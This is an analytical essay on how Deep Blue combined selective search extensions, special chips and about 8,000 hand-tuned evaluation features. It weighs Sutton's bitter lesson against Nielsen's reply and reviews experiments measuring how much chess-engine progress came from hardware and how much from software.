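The search ran in three stages. In a typical 12-ply search, the master computer searched the first four plies in software, which multiplied the number of positions about a thousandfold. It divided the resulting positions among the 30 nodes, which searched four more plies, also in software. The chips then searched the last four plies and the captures beyond them. By Hsu's figures, the software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth.

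Deep Blue divided its search between software and chips, which let the team put complicated decisions where they slowed the search least. The software kept a transposition table and could apply elaborate rules about which lines to search further. The chips had no such table and ran a simple, fixed search extremely fast.

### Two plies given up for forcing lines

Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an International Master, and its designers saw that he had searched significantly deeper than the machine. They concluded that a search of uniform depth would never look as far ahead as a strong player does along the important lines. Deep Blue's software therefore searched more deeply along forcing lines, in which one side makes a threat and the other has very few good answers.

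Ideally the program would add two plies for every forcing move and its forced reply, so that such pairs used up none of the normal depth. In practice a search with that rule almost never ends, because one forcing line leads to another. Campbell and colleagues solved this by giving each side credit for its forced moves, in fractions of a ply that were multiples of a quarter. The program extended the search only when a side had accumulated at least two plies of credit, so it took a series of forced replies, not just one, to deepen the search.

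If a side has 2.5 plies of credit, the program searches one ply deeper and cuts the credit to 1.5. With 3.25, it searches two plies deeper and leaves 1.25. Each time, it also subtracts the same amount from the opponent's credit, though never below zero. Without that deduction, a line in which both sides kept making forced moves would have grown without limit.

Deep Blue found most forced moves by searching, and it gave them credit toward a deeper search of the lines they led to. It ran a shallower search to see whether one move was much better than all the others. To detect a threat, it let one side pass and checked whether that side then lost quickly. If a player had only one legal move, the credit was large, because there were no alternatives to examine. Only a few of the rules for giving credit were specific to chess, such as one about pushing a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop. The idea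 of following forcing lines came from watching strong players, but the method would work in many other games.

In a test on a single node with 24 chips, a 12-ply search went at least eight plies deep in software and as many as 24 along forcing lines. The chips searched further, bringing the estimated maximum depth to about 40 plies.

These extensions typically reduced the full-width search depth by about two plies. Each additional ply takes six times the computation, so recovering those two plies would have required a machine 36 times as fast. By the team's rule of 200 rating points per ply, the extensions had to add about 400 points to make up for the lost depth, or somewhat less if extra plies bring smaller gains at that depth. Campbell and colleagues regarded the remaining 12 plies as insurance against simple errors.

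"Brute force" is therefore a poor description of how Deep Blue searched. Greenblatt's program used its assessments of moves to discard some of them, whereas Deep Blue searched nearly every move to a basic depth and used its assessments to choose a few to search more deeply.

Deep Blue's designers left out null-move pruning, a general method, because they thought the early research on it was too weak to justify building it into the chips. They later conceded that adding pruning might have improved the search significantly.

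### What the eight thousand features were

Each chip's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, gave each a value and added up the values. A fast evaluation, which took one clock cycle, added the values of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stood on. A slow evaluation then scanned the board one file (column) at a time and scored such things as pawn structure, trapped pieces and the safety of the king. The chip skipped the slow evaluation when the fast score was already conclusive, and at normal search depths it needed the slow one for only about 15% of positions.

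Campbell and colleagues explain one table in detail, the one for rooks on files. For each file, the chip computed the answers to five questions and looked up the value for that combination. The last column below gives the answers for a white rook on an open central file.

| Question about the file | Possible answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an enemy pawn on it? | 2 | No |
| What stands in the rook's way? | 4 | Nothing, so it can safely reach the far end |
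| Does the rook's own side have a pawn on it? | 2 | No |
| How many rooks are there that are not behind their own pawns? | 3 | One |
| How close is the file to the centre? | 4 | As close as possible |

There are 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations, and White and Black each have a table of that size. Every entry holds a basic value, which the chip adds directly to the score. It also holds two king-attack settings, one for when the players have castled on the same side and one for opposite sides. If the file is next to the enemy king, the chip multiplies the basic value by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, depending on the setting, and adds the result to its score for king safety. It then reduces that score as pieces leave the board, because an exposed king matters less in an endgame.

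One refinement gave a rook about half the value of an open file when its own pawn blocked the file but could open it by capturing an enemy pawn. This rule could substitute for search, since the file might not open until long after the twelfth ply. Campbell and colleagues say the rule was "of critical importance" in the second game of the 1997 match.

The same game also shows what the search could do. A queen move would have won material but given Kasparov active play. Deep Blue took about 15 minutes, five times its normal allowance, and chose a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov thought the move so unlike a computer's that he suggested people had interfered. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that both lines were within the machine's search depth, and that the queen move's score had fallen as the search continued. But they also marvelled at how well the program weighed material against position,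 which it did with its evaluation function.

The figure of 8,000 overstates how many chess ideas Deep Blue contained. Five questions about rooks account for 384 of the entries, and another 1,024 give a value for each kind of piece on each square, which most chess programs had. The 38 feature groups are a better measure of how much human knowledge the machine contained. Still, each entry needed a sensible weight, and the designers set the large majority by hand.

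Much of this knowledge was new in 1997. After the 1996 defeat, the team redesigned the evaluation function and increased the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. They added some to correct particular mistakes from the games with Kasparov, and others after test games against the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who became the team's consultant after beating a small version of Deep Blue 2–0. In the conference slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu said the aim was to cover every evaluation term in the chess books and every known weakness of computers. The team also adjusted the weights in software between games of the rematch.

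One automatic tool varied the weights to find features that barely responded to them. The team then examined those features by hand and changed several. Another tool, which used a method developed by IBM's Gerald Tesauro, learned weights for the pawns that shelter the king. The hand-set values turned out to be systematically too low, and the team raised them before the rematch. Sutton is right that learning played only a small part in Deep Blue, but where the designers tried it, it improved on values that experts had set.

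*The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) records a panel at which Hsu argued for an almost "knowledge-free" chess machine. Capable players had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without significant improvement, and had occasionally made it worse. He proposed that people should only tell the program which features mattered, such as an isolated pawn, and leave most of the weighting to statistics from a database of good games. By 1997, however, he was putting as much chess knowledge as possible onto Deep Blue's chip.

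Deep Blue also had knowledge of the openings. Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared a book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and the machine checked each one overnight. The program also consulted a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus, worth up to half a pawn, to moves that strong players had chosen often or with success. It still chose a different move if its search rated that move higher by more than the bonus. None of the preparation aimed specifically at Kasparov came up in the rematch. Its endgame databases, which covered every position with five or fewer pieces, did not play a critical role either.

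The team's work after the 1996 match shows that it thought the machine lacked chess knowledge more than speed. The designers judged the search acceptable and devoted the "vast majority" of their time to designing, testing and tuning the evaluation function. By their own estimate, the 480 chips gave only 8% to 12% of the ideal speed-up, equivalent to about 40 to 60 chips working perfectly. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster. At 200 points for a sixfold increase in speed, that would have added some 80 to 150 rating points. The team still left the parallel search almost unchanged, and Hsu called chip speed "secondary" in his slides.

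### Chips in place of general computers

Each of Deep Blue's chips had about 1.5 million transistors and could do nothing but play chess. The move generator on each chip was an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square, wired together to match the way the pieces move. In the design that Hsu and colleagues described in 1995, the evaluation function took up two thirds of the chip's area, and the circuits that controlled the search took up only about 5%.

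Deep Blue's move generator contained little beyond the rules of chess, but its evaluation function contained what players had learned about good positions. Although Sutton uses Deep Blue as an example of a search-based machine, most of its silicon held the kind of human knowledge he warns against.

The team built its own chips because ordinary computers could not have done the work. Deep Blue's 30 processors ran at 120 or 135 megahertz and together had 3.6 billion clock cycles a second. At the machine's average speed in the match, 126 million positions a second, that came to about 29 cycles per position, hardly more than an IBM 704 would have had in 1957 for a full-width search of four plies. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for a single position. At 40,000 instructions per position, one chip searching 2 to 2.5 million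 positions a second was equivalent to a computer executing about 100 billion instructions a second, and the whole machine to one executing about 5 trillion.

The figure of 40,000 instructions per position is an upper estimate. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues assumed 2,000 to 3,000 for the chip they were then designing, which made it equal to a computer running 10 billion instructions a second. The later chip had a larger evaluation function, but an efficient program would skip much of what the chip computed. Even at 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position, matching Deep Blue's speed in the match would have needed roughly 250 to 380 billion instructions a second.

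The chips also removed the trade-off between knowledge and speed that other programmers faced. Evaluating a position on the chip took the same time however many features the evaluation included, so the designers could add knowledge without losing speed until they ran out of chip area or time.

Deep Blue's chip took more than three years to design, and the team could not add new features to it afterwards. Deep Thought 2's circuits could not recognise an endgame in which each side has one bishop and the two stand on squares of opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The team had to correct the score in software, which slowed the machine and caused errors in the search. They gave Deep Blue a connection for an external programmable chip that could recognise new patterns, but did not use it in 1997.

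An accidental experiment in early 1997 comes close to separating the value of Deep Blue's chess knowledge from that of its speed. A hardware bug and a slower clock reduced a single chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on a 180-megahertz PC. The team played it against two of the top commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger in games between machines. The Elo formula gives a similar result, since a player rated 200 points higher scores about 76% on average, and the chance of ten wins in a row at that rate is about 6%.

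At an equal number of positions per second, the program with more knowledge won easily. But the chip's search was also different, so knowledge may not explain the whole margin, and Hsu warned that the chip kept exploiting the same weaknesses in its opponents. A bigger problem is that the experiment equalized positions rather than computation. At 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second, the PC program spent roughly 500 to 1,300 clock cycles on each position, or a few thousand instructions at most, while the chip did the equivalent of up to 40,000. With the same number of instructions, the chip's program could have searched perhaps a tenth as many positions as its opponent or fewer, and it might have lost. The experiment suggests that more knowledge helps when both sides search the same number of positions, but it does not settle whether that holds when both use the same amount of computation.

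In 1997, then, the general-purpose computation needed to beat Kasparov was expensive. IBM's team got round the problem by building hardware just for chess. Hsu expected that a newer manufacturing process would soon allow a chip fast enough for a desktop computer to challenge the world champion. Desktop computers later did so with ordinary programs and no special chip.

### Sutton's reading and Nielsen's

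Sutton describes Deep Blue as "a simpler, search-based approach with special hardware and software" that proved far more effective than methods based on human understanding. This is still the usual account, and Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) repeats it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written a textbook on neural networks, replied to Sutton that Deep Blue was a hybrid, a triumph of expert knowledge as well as of search. He gave the rule about rooks and capturing pawns as one example of many.

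Nielsen also objected to Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective. "Ultimately" could mean in five years or in a hundred, so the claim doesn't help anyone decide what to build over the next five or ten. He guessed that the method of AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He admitted he had no evidence for this, but the guess is consistent with the shortage of general-purpose computation that led Hsu to build chips.

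Nielsen describes Deep Blue better than Sutton does. The best reply on Sutton's behalf is that every chess program needs some evaluation function, and that Deep Blue differed from earlier programs in how much it searched. Sutton's word "simpler" is also a comparison, and a weighted sum at the end of each line is simple compared with the plans that Paradise generated.

The team's forecast supports this reply. Between Deep Thought and the 1997 machine, speed rose from 700,000 to 126 million positions a second, a factor of 180. If each extra ply requires six times the speed, that is nearly three plies, or about 580 points by the rule the team used. They had set out to close a gap of 550 points. The forecast did not include any gain from new chess knowledge, and it was nearly right about the search speed at which a machine would draw level with Kasparov.

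This may overstate the contribution of search, because the rule assumes that each ply adds as much strength as the one before. Thompson's experiments suggested that the gains shrink, though Hsu and colleagues thought later machines had shown otherwise. Just before the rematch, DeCoste, in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, cited evidence of significant diminishing returns from about the tenth ply, and doubted that Deep Blue's style would be enough to beat Kasparov. If he was right about the returns, something besides speed must have helped it win, and the new evaluation function is the obvious candidate.

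Comparing the 1996 and 1997 matches gives more support to the role of chess knowledge. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited the victory to "brute calculating ability". Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disagreed in the same article. They reasoned that each additional ply multiplied Deep Blue's work by four or five, so a machine twice as fast could search only a fraction of a ply deeper. Yet every grandmaster watching had noticed a change in the quality of its play, so they concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge.

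Simon and Munakata were guessing at the machine's contents from outside, but the designers' later account of how they spent the year supports their guess. How much the better chess knowledge helped is harder to establish. Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 in 1996, which corresponds to a rating 120 points below Kasparov's, and 3.5 out of 6 in 1997, which corresponds to about 60 points above. Doubling the speed should account for about 80 points of this 180-point gain, which leaves about 100 for better knowledge, better luck and worse play by Kasparov. Each six-game score has a standard error of about 100 rating points, so the match results alone cannot show that the knowledge helped.

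The figures suggest that search accounted for most of the improvement from Deep Thought to a machine that could challenge Kasparov, and that adding chess knowledge was the better use of effort for the last step. Doubling the search a second time would have taken many more chips or a long effort on the parallel code, while the evaluation function had gaps that a grandmaster could point out in an afternoon. Campbell and colleagues declined to name a single cause and called the search capacity, the selective extensions and the evaluation function all critical. They report no matches played with most of the evaluation features switched off, which would have tested the contribution of knowledge directly.

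### Whether the chess programmers were dismayed

Sutton also writes that most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, were dismayed by the 1997 result and "were not good losers".

By 1997, full-width search had led computer chess for two decades. Hsu traces a line of top programs from Chess 4.5 through Belle, Cray Blitz, Hitech (a special-purpose machine from Carnegie Mellon) and Deep Thought, and he calls all modern chess programs clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another. At a 1991 panel, Robert Levinson of the University of California, whose own program learned patterns from its games and looked only one ply ahead, complained that brute-force search had been so successful that "little else has been tried". By then, researchers who built knowledge-based alternatives were a minority and were aware of it.

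Most of the published reactions were also friendly. Schaeffer and Plaat, both specialists in game-playing programs, wrote in the field's journal that the IBM team deserved "the hearty congratulations of the entire computer-chess community". Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, said a possible win would be "a glorious success for AI" and was annoyed only that IBM denied using artificial intelligence. Lake (1997), at the University of Alberta, thought people should be impressed. Researchers may have been less generous in private, but these few published opinions are the opposite of what Sutton describes.

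The evidence better supports what Sutton says about the doubts before the match. In 1991, Schaeffer predicted that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the world champion in a match for a long time, because it was easy to set up positions that a program would not understand even if it ran a thousand times faster. On the same panel, Tony Marsland expected a computer to win a 12-game match within 25 years. Deep Blue won a six-game match six years later. DeCoste still had doubts in 1997. These forecasters underestimated search, which is consistent with Sutton's lesson.

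Some researchers were also disappointed with computer chess years before the match, but for a different reason. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) wrote that it had lost its prominent place in artificial intelligence. At the 1991 panel, Schaeffer complained that because faster programs so reliably played better, researchers spent their time making a move generator 10% quicker and neglected long-term projects, such as programs that learn. He was criticizing researchers who built for speed for settling for quick gains, the same criticism Sutton makes of researchers who build in knowledge.

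## Modern programs on slow computers, and old programs on fast ones

IBM's team built special chips because no ordinary computer of 1997 could run its program fast enough. A better program might have played as well with far less speed. To test this, someone has to run a later program with 1990s computing power and see how well it plays.

### Stockfish 8 on a 1994 desktop computer

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), an article on the forum LessWrong, estimates how well Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 with a hand-written evaluation function, would have played on older computers. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions the program could search, and ran about 10,000 games against slower copies of the program and older programs with known ratings. He then used published benchmarks to convert each limit into millions of instructions per second (MIPS),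 and MIPS into the year when a desktop computer reached that speed.

Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 on 2019 hardware. With the thinking time of the 1997 match, its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, on sale from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. So an ordinary desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at the champion's level three years before Deep Blue did.

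In three minutes, a 68-MIPS machine executes about 12 billion instructions. Deep Blue searched 23 billion positions in that time. At its designers' early estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position, that is equivalent to 46 to 69 trillion instructions, or roughly 4,000 to 6,000 times as much computation. Hippke instead compares the best desktop programs of each period, and estimates that better software gained two to three orders of magnitude, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. He took Sutton's essay to mean that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two at most, a figure that Sutton does not give and that the evidence from chess would contradict.

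The conversion to old machines is the least certain step. Hippke thinks his estimates of computation are off by perhaps 20%, and certainly by less than 50%. In his second study, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), he collected speeds that other people had measured for Stockfish 8 on old processors. It searched about 1,000 positions a second on a 33-megahertz 386, 6,200 on a 75-megahertz Pentium and 127,000 on a 500-megahertz Pentium III, or about 33,000, 12,000 and 4,000 clock cycles per position. Stockfish stores the board in 64-bit words, one bit for each square, and these processors handle 32 bits at a time, so the program runs inefficiently on them. The second study's numbers differ somewhat from the first's, but the general picture is the same, with a rating of about 3000 on a good 1997 desktop computer.

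These speeds also show that Stockfish 8 did not win by searching more positions. The best commercial program of 1997 searched at least 140,000 positions a second on a 180-megahertz PC. At 12,000 cycles per position, Stockfish 8 would search about 15,000 a second on the same machine.

Hippke left the computer's memory at its modern size, so the slowed program had the advantage of a large transposition table. This advantage is probably small. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports that a later version lost about 48 points in one-minute games when the testers cut its table from 64 megabytes to one. The one-megabyte table was 90% full, and a slow machine takes much longer to fill a table.

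The rating of 2850 is uncertain because Hippke got it from games between programs, whereas Kasparov earned his rating against people. Programs and people have played too few games against each other to put the two ratings on a common scale. Kasparov was also good at finding a machine's weaknesses, as he showed in 1996.

Hippke found that the advantage shrank on still slower machines. On a 386 from the late 1980s, Stockfish 8 was not so far ahead of the programs of the day. "On very slow hardware, you can't do very much," he wrote, whatever the algorithm.

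Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a large neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish 8 as computation was reduced. Hippke estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, and that Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computation for the same rating. With little computation, the program with hand-written knowledge was therefore stronger than the one that had learned its evaluation, but only by one doubling of speed, or perhaps 100 rating points. This is based on a single comparison, made without the graphics processors Leela was designed for, and an old machine may not have enough memory to hold the network.

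### What a doubling of the budget is worth

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Laskos measured how much a program gains from more search. He had Houdini 3, one of the strongest programs of the early 2010s, play against itself with one side searching twice as many positions per move as the other. He ran about 5,000 games for each pairing up to 128,000 positions, about 2,000 for each of the next three, and about 1,000 for each of the last three.

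| Positions per move | Wins for the larger budget | Draws | Losses | Elo gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 v 2,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 |
| 8,000 v 4,000 | 74% | 18% | 7% | 280 |
| 16,000 v 8,000 | 68% | 23% | 9% | 237 |
| 32,000 v 16,000 | 63% | 27% | 9% | 208 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | 57% | 33% | 10% | 179 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | 52% | 38% | 10% | 156 |
| 256,000 v 128,000 | 47% | 43% | 10% | 136 |
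| 512,000 v 256,000 | 45% | 47% | 8% | 134 |
| 1 million v 512,000 | 40% | 51% | 8% | 115 |
| 2 million v 1 million | 34% | 57% | 8% | 93 |
| 4 million v 2 million | 31% | 61% | 9% | 79 |
| 8 million v 4 million | 29% | 64% | 7% | 78 |

The first six doublings add about 1,360 points and the next six add about 640. Laskos fitted a rule of thumb to the results, in which doubling a budget of N positions adds about 18,100 / (ln N)² points. This gives 313 points for N = 2,000 and 78 for N = 4 million.

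The curve flattens partly because the program makes fewer mistakes as it searches more. At 2,000 positions per move, Houdini misses simple tactics, and it would find many of them by searching another 2,000. At 4 million, it makes few simple mistakes that more searching could fix.

Draws account for much of the rest. The side with the smaller budget wins 7% to 10% of the games in every row, but as both sides improve, it draws more of the games it would otherwise have lost. The side with the larger budget wins 11 games for each one it loses in the first row, about five in the sixth, and between 3.6 and 5.4 in the rows below that. So the advantage of searching more shrinks up to about 100,000 positions per move, and beyond that the Elo gain falls mostly because more games end in draws.

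The number of draws depends on where the games start. *Useful data* reports one-minute games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 from two sets of openings. Stockfish 17 led by 72 rating points with ordinary openings and by 164 with openings that already gave one side an advantage. The measured rating gap between two programs therefore depends partly on how they are tested.

Rating differences measured in games between versions of the same program are also too large. Hippke's third study, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), compares two measures of the progress from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13. The project's own tests, in which each version plays an earlier one, add up to 631 points, while a public rating list with many different programs shows 379. If Laskos's figures are inflated in the same proportion, a doubling at 2 million positions adds about 47 points instead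 of 79. The same bias would make Hippke's result for the 486 slightly too conservative, since part of his scale came from Stockfish 8 playing slower copies of itself.

Researchers argued for years about whether the shrinking gains in Belle's games were real. In 1997 Junghanns and colleagues noted that extra plies helped less and less in Othello and draughts. They argued that chess had diminishing returns too, but that match results did not show them for programs searching up to nine plies, because those programs made so many errors that another ply still corrected plenty of them.

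Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, was not convinced by the 1997 study's evidence for diminishing returns from deeper search. The study had played only 80 games per match, and he calculated that a match needs at least 1,000 to show the effect reliably. Its program's scores had also risen from six plies onwards, which was evidence against diminishing returns. In his own matches with Fritz 6, a seven-ply version was 169 points stronger than a six-ply one, but a 12-ply version was only 84 points stronger than an 11-ply one. As with Houdini, the deeper side's losses stayed at about 11% while wins turned into draws.

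The flattening may also depend on how much chess knowledge a program has. Heinz lists a 1990 experiment in which Hitech gained 195 points per ply, while Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, gained 232. With 16 games per match, the difference could easily be chance. Guid and Bratko had three programs analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns depend on the quality of the evaluation function. If an extra ply is worth less to a program with more chess knowledge, search and knowledge are partly substitutes.

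The table shows why Hippke's gap closes on very slow machines. Suppose a new program leads an old one by L rating points, and each doubling of computation adds g points to the old program's rating. The old program then needs L/g doublings to catch up, or 2^(L/g) times as much computation. Closing a 300-point lead takes one doubling where g is 300, but almost four doublings, a factor of 14, where g is 79. The same lead in points can therefore save much less computation on a slow machine.

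A hobby experiment fits this. Petersen (2021), in *Old code (dedicated comp) vs New code (Stockfish) Tournament*, slowed Stockfish 13 to about 300 positions a second and played it against an emulated Mephisto Genius, a program for dedicated chess computers of the 1990s. Stockfish scored 92% over 59 games, a lead of about 375 points. It had less than a minute per move, so it searched something like 15,000 positions. If a doubling was worth about 220 points there, as it was for Houdini 3, Genius would have needed only about three times as much computation to draw level. (Stockfish 13 contains a small neural network trained beforehand on much faster computers, so it brought more to the match than its 300 positions a second.)

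### How newer programs skip most of the tree

Much of the improvement comes from two search rules, null-move pruning and late-move reductions.

Letting a player pass can save the program a lot of work. Suppose the search reaches a position where White is a rook up and has the move, and Black already has a line elsewhere in the tree that holds White to a one-pawn lead. If White can get at least a one-pawn lead here, Black will never allow this position, so the program can stop searching it.

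To prove this by ordinary alpha-beta search to six plies, the program must check all 35 replies at each of Black's three turns, or at least 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 leaves. With null-move pruning, it first lets White pass, then searches only three plies, starting with Black's move, instead of the remaining five. This takes 35 × 35 = 1,225 leaves. If White still has +4 after Black's best use of the free move, the program assumes that a real move would also have kept White above +1, and it stops searching the position. If the score falls below +1, the program searches the position normally, and the failed test has added only about 3% to the work.

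The program applies the same test throughout the tree, so the savings multiply. The test can be wrong if Black has a threat that takes more than three plies to carry out, or if White is in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse and passing would be best. Zugzwang is rare in chess except when few pieces are left, so programs usually switch the test off in those endgames.

Late-move reductions rely on move ordering. If a program puts its most promising moves first, the best one will rarely be near the end of the list, so the program searches the late moves less deeply.

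| Move, in order | First search | Score | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a capture | 7 plies | +0.3 | Keeps it as the best so far |
| 2, a check | 7 plies | −0.4 | Rejects it |
| 3, another capture | 7 plies | −0.1 | Rejects it |
| 4, a rook move | 5 plies | −0.2 | Rejects it without a full search |
| 5, a pawn move | 5 plies | +0.6 | Searches it again to 7 plies, gets +0.5 and makes it the new best |
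| 6 to 35 | 5 plies | All below +0.5 | Rejects them without a full search |

If each ply multiplies the work by six, a search that is two plies shallower takes 1/36 of the work. Three moves at full depth, 32 at reduced depth and one repeat at full depth come to 3 + 32/36 + 1, or about 4.9 full searches instead of 35. This sum is rough, because the first move takes more work than the others. The drawback is that a quiet move whose point appears only on the sixth or seventh ply will look worse than it is.

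This resembles Shannon's Type B, but a modern program finds the moves it missed when given more computation. The early Northwestern programs permanently discarded moves that looked bad. A modern program searches such moves less deeply, searches them again if the result is surprisingly good, and looks two plies further into them when the whole search goes two plies deeper. *Lesson 17A Modern Chess AI Whitepaper v14* (2026) describes modern programs as reconciling Shannon's two strategies.

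*Useful data* also gives the number of positions that successive versions of Stockfish searched to reach a given depth from the starting position.

| Depth | Stockfish 10 (2018) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27,338 | 3,634 | 8 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 631,000 | 7 |
| 30 | 135 million | 6.3 million | 21 |
| 49 | 121 billion | 357 million | 338 |

A full-width search with perfect move ordering would need at least 105 million positions for ten plies. Belle's work grew about 5.5-fold with each ply, while Stockfish 17's grows about 1.7-fold on average over the first 30 plies. These depths are nominal. Stockfish 17 has cut short many more lines by the time it reports a depth of 30, so the ratios in the table do not measure strength. In matches, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much thinking time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16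 times in one-minute games.

### Chess knowledge or general technique?

Neither null-move pruning nor late-move reductions are defined in terms of particular pieces. Null-move pruning needs only what alpha-beta needs, plus a game in which having the move is almost always an advantage. That condition is a fact about chess, though a very broad one, and the rule works poorly in draughts, where players often have to make a move that hurts them. Late-move reductions need only a good ordering of the moves, much of which a program works out from its own search.

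Programmers add chess-specific exceptions to the two rules. They usually exempt checks and captures from reductions, and they restrict null moves in endgames. These exceptions make the rules safer, but the rules themselves save the computation, and they belong with alpha-beta among the general algorithms that Sutton accepts.

Hippke's experiments do not show how much of Stockfish 8's lead on a 486 came from search, because he slowed down the whole program, including an evaluation function that contained a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge. Replacing that function with a bare count of pieces and then slowing the program down would help answer the question.

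Even the hand-written parts depend partly on cheap computation. The *Lesson 17A* paper points out that large-scale tuning became practical once automated systems could run millions of test games. The Stockfish project's comparisons of its own versions 7 to 10 took 40,000 games each. A programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 on a 486 but could not have developed it on one. At three minutes a move, a game lasts about four hours, so 40,000 games would have taken 18 years. Hippke's MIPS figures cover the small amount of computation used during play but leave out the computation used in development, which was very large by the standards of the 1990s.

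### Old programs on new machines

Hippke's third study did the reverse, testing an old program on a modern computer. He wanted one that would still run there and chose Rebel 6, from a line of programs that had been among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played against a recent Stockfish on modern hardware.

A score of zero sets only a lower limit on the gap. If Rebel had been drawing more than about three games in 1,000, a run without a draw would have been unlikely, and by the Elo formula that rate corresponds to a gap of about 1,100 points. Rating lists had already put Rebel, running on a 90-megahertz Pentium, 1,129 points behind Stockfish 13. A quarter-century of faster hardware therefore seems to have closed surprisingly little of the gap. Rebel ran through an adapter that took up some of its time, so it may not have made good use of the machine. The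 old and new ratings may also not be on the same scale.

Hippke got a measurable result by comparing two programs closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well (the uncertainty range was 30 to 35). A good desktop processor of 2021 ran Stockfish only about eight times as fast as one from 2013. With eight times as much computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points, which is half of the 379-point gap between the two programs on the public list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the project's own tests. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress over those eight years, and software the rest.

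The two measurements do not fit together well. An eightfold increase is three doublings, which added 189 points, or 63 each. The two further doublings needed to reach 32 times must then have added between 190 and 442 points together, although later doublings should add less than earlier ones. Counting only doublings is safer than using the ratings. Hardware supplied three and software five, so hardware's share was three eighths, or 38%. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, in matches of about 100 games, and his sample command lists Stockfish 14 where his text lists 13.

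The gap has since widened. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci (2026) gave Houdini 6, a top program of about 2017, a hundred times as much thinking time as Stockfish 18. Houdini had 15 minutes for the game plus ten seconds a move, and Stockfish had nine seconds plus a tenth of a second a move. Stockfish won by 65.5 to 34.5. A hundred games is a small sample, but the lead of about 110 Elo points is more than four times its standard error. The result suggests that changes in software were worth more than a hundredfold increase in thinking time. Those changes include the neural network that Stockfish now uses to evaluate positions, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train it.

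### How much of the progress computing power explains

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They collected ratings and search speeds for 31 programs, from the IBM 704 program of 1957 to the world computer championship of 2019, and fitted a straight line to them. Ten times as much computing power went with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the differences in rating. (Neil Thompson, of MIT, is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.)

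That 88% is not the share of progress caused by faster hardware. Search speeds and software both improved steadily over those 60 years, so a line fitted to speed alone also picks up the effect of better software. The paper's conclusion allows for this by crediting computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". As evidence of causation, the authors cite experiments by researchers in each field, but they concede that this argument is weaker for chess after 1997.

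Their line also uses positions per second as its measure of computing power, so a program that does more work on each position appears to have a slower computer. Stockfish 8 searched 6,200 positions a second on a 75-megahertz Pentium, and the line predicts a rating of about 2000 at that speed. Hippke estimates that Stockfish would have played at 2850 or better. The difference of at least 850 points is nearly five times the typical error of the fit. The line describes how programs and computers improved together, and it is a poor guide to how well a program could play on a given computer.

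Rating lists have the same difficulty. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the Swedish list of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and found one notable jump, in 2008, worth about four years of normal progress. The list's organisers had moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a strong new version of Rybka appeared. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time, which suggests that both the faster computer and Rybka contributed to the jump.

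Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for top-level chess peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and has since fallen. Chess programs kept improving while their owners spent less on hardware.

### Adapting to bigger computers

If programmers design for the computers of the future, as Sutton recommends, newer programs might do well only with a lot of compute. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He divided progress into gains from bigger computers, better software, and software better suited to bigger computers. A programmer with a small machine benefits from the second but not the third.

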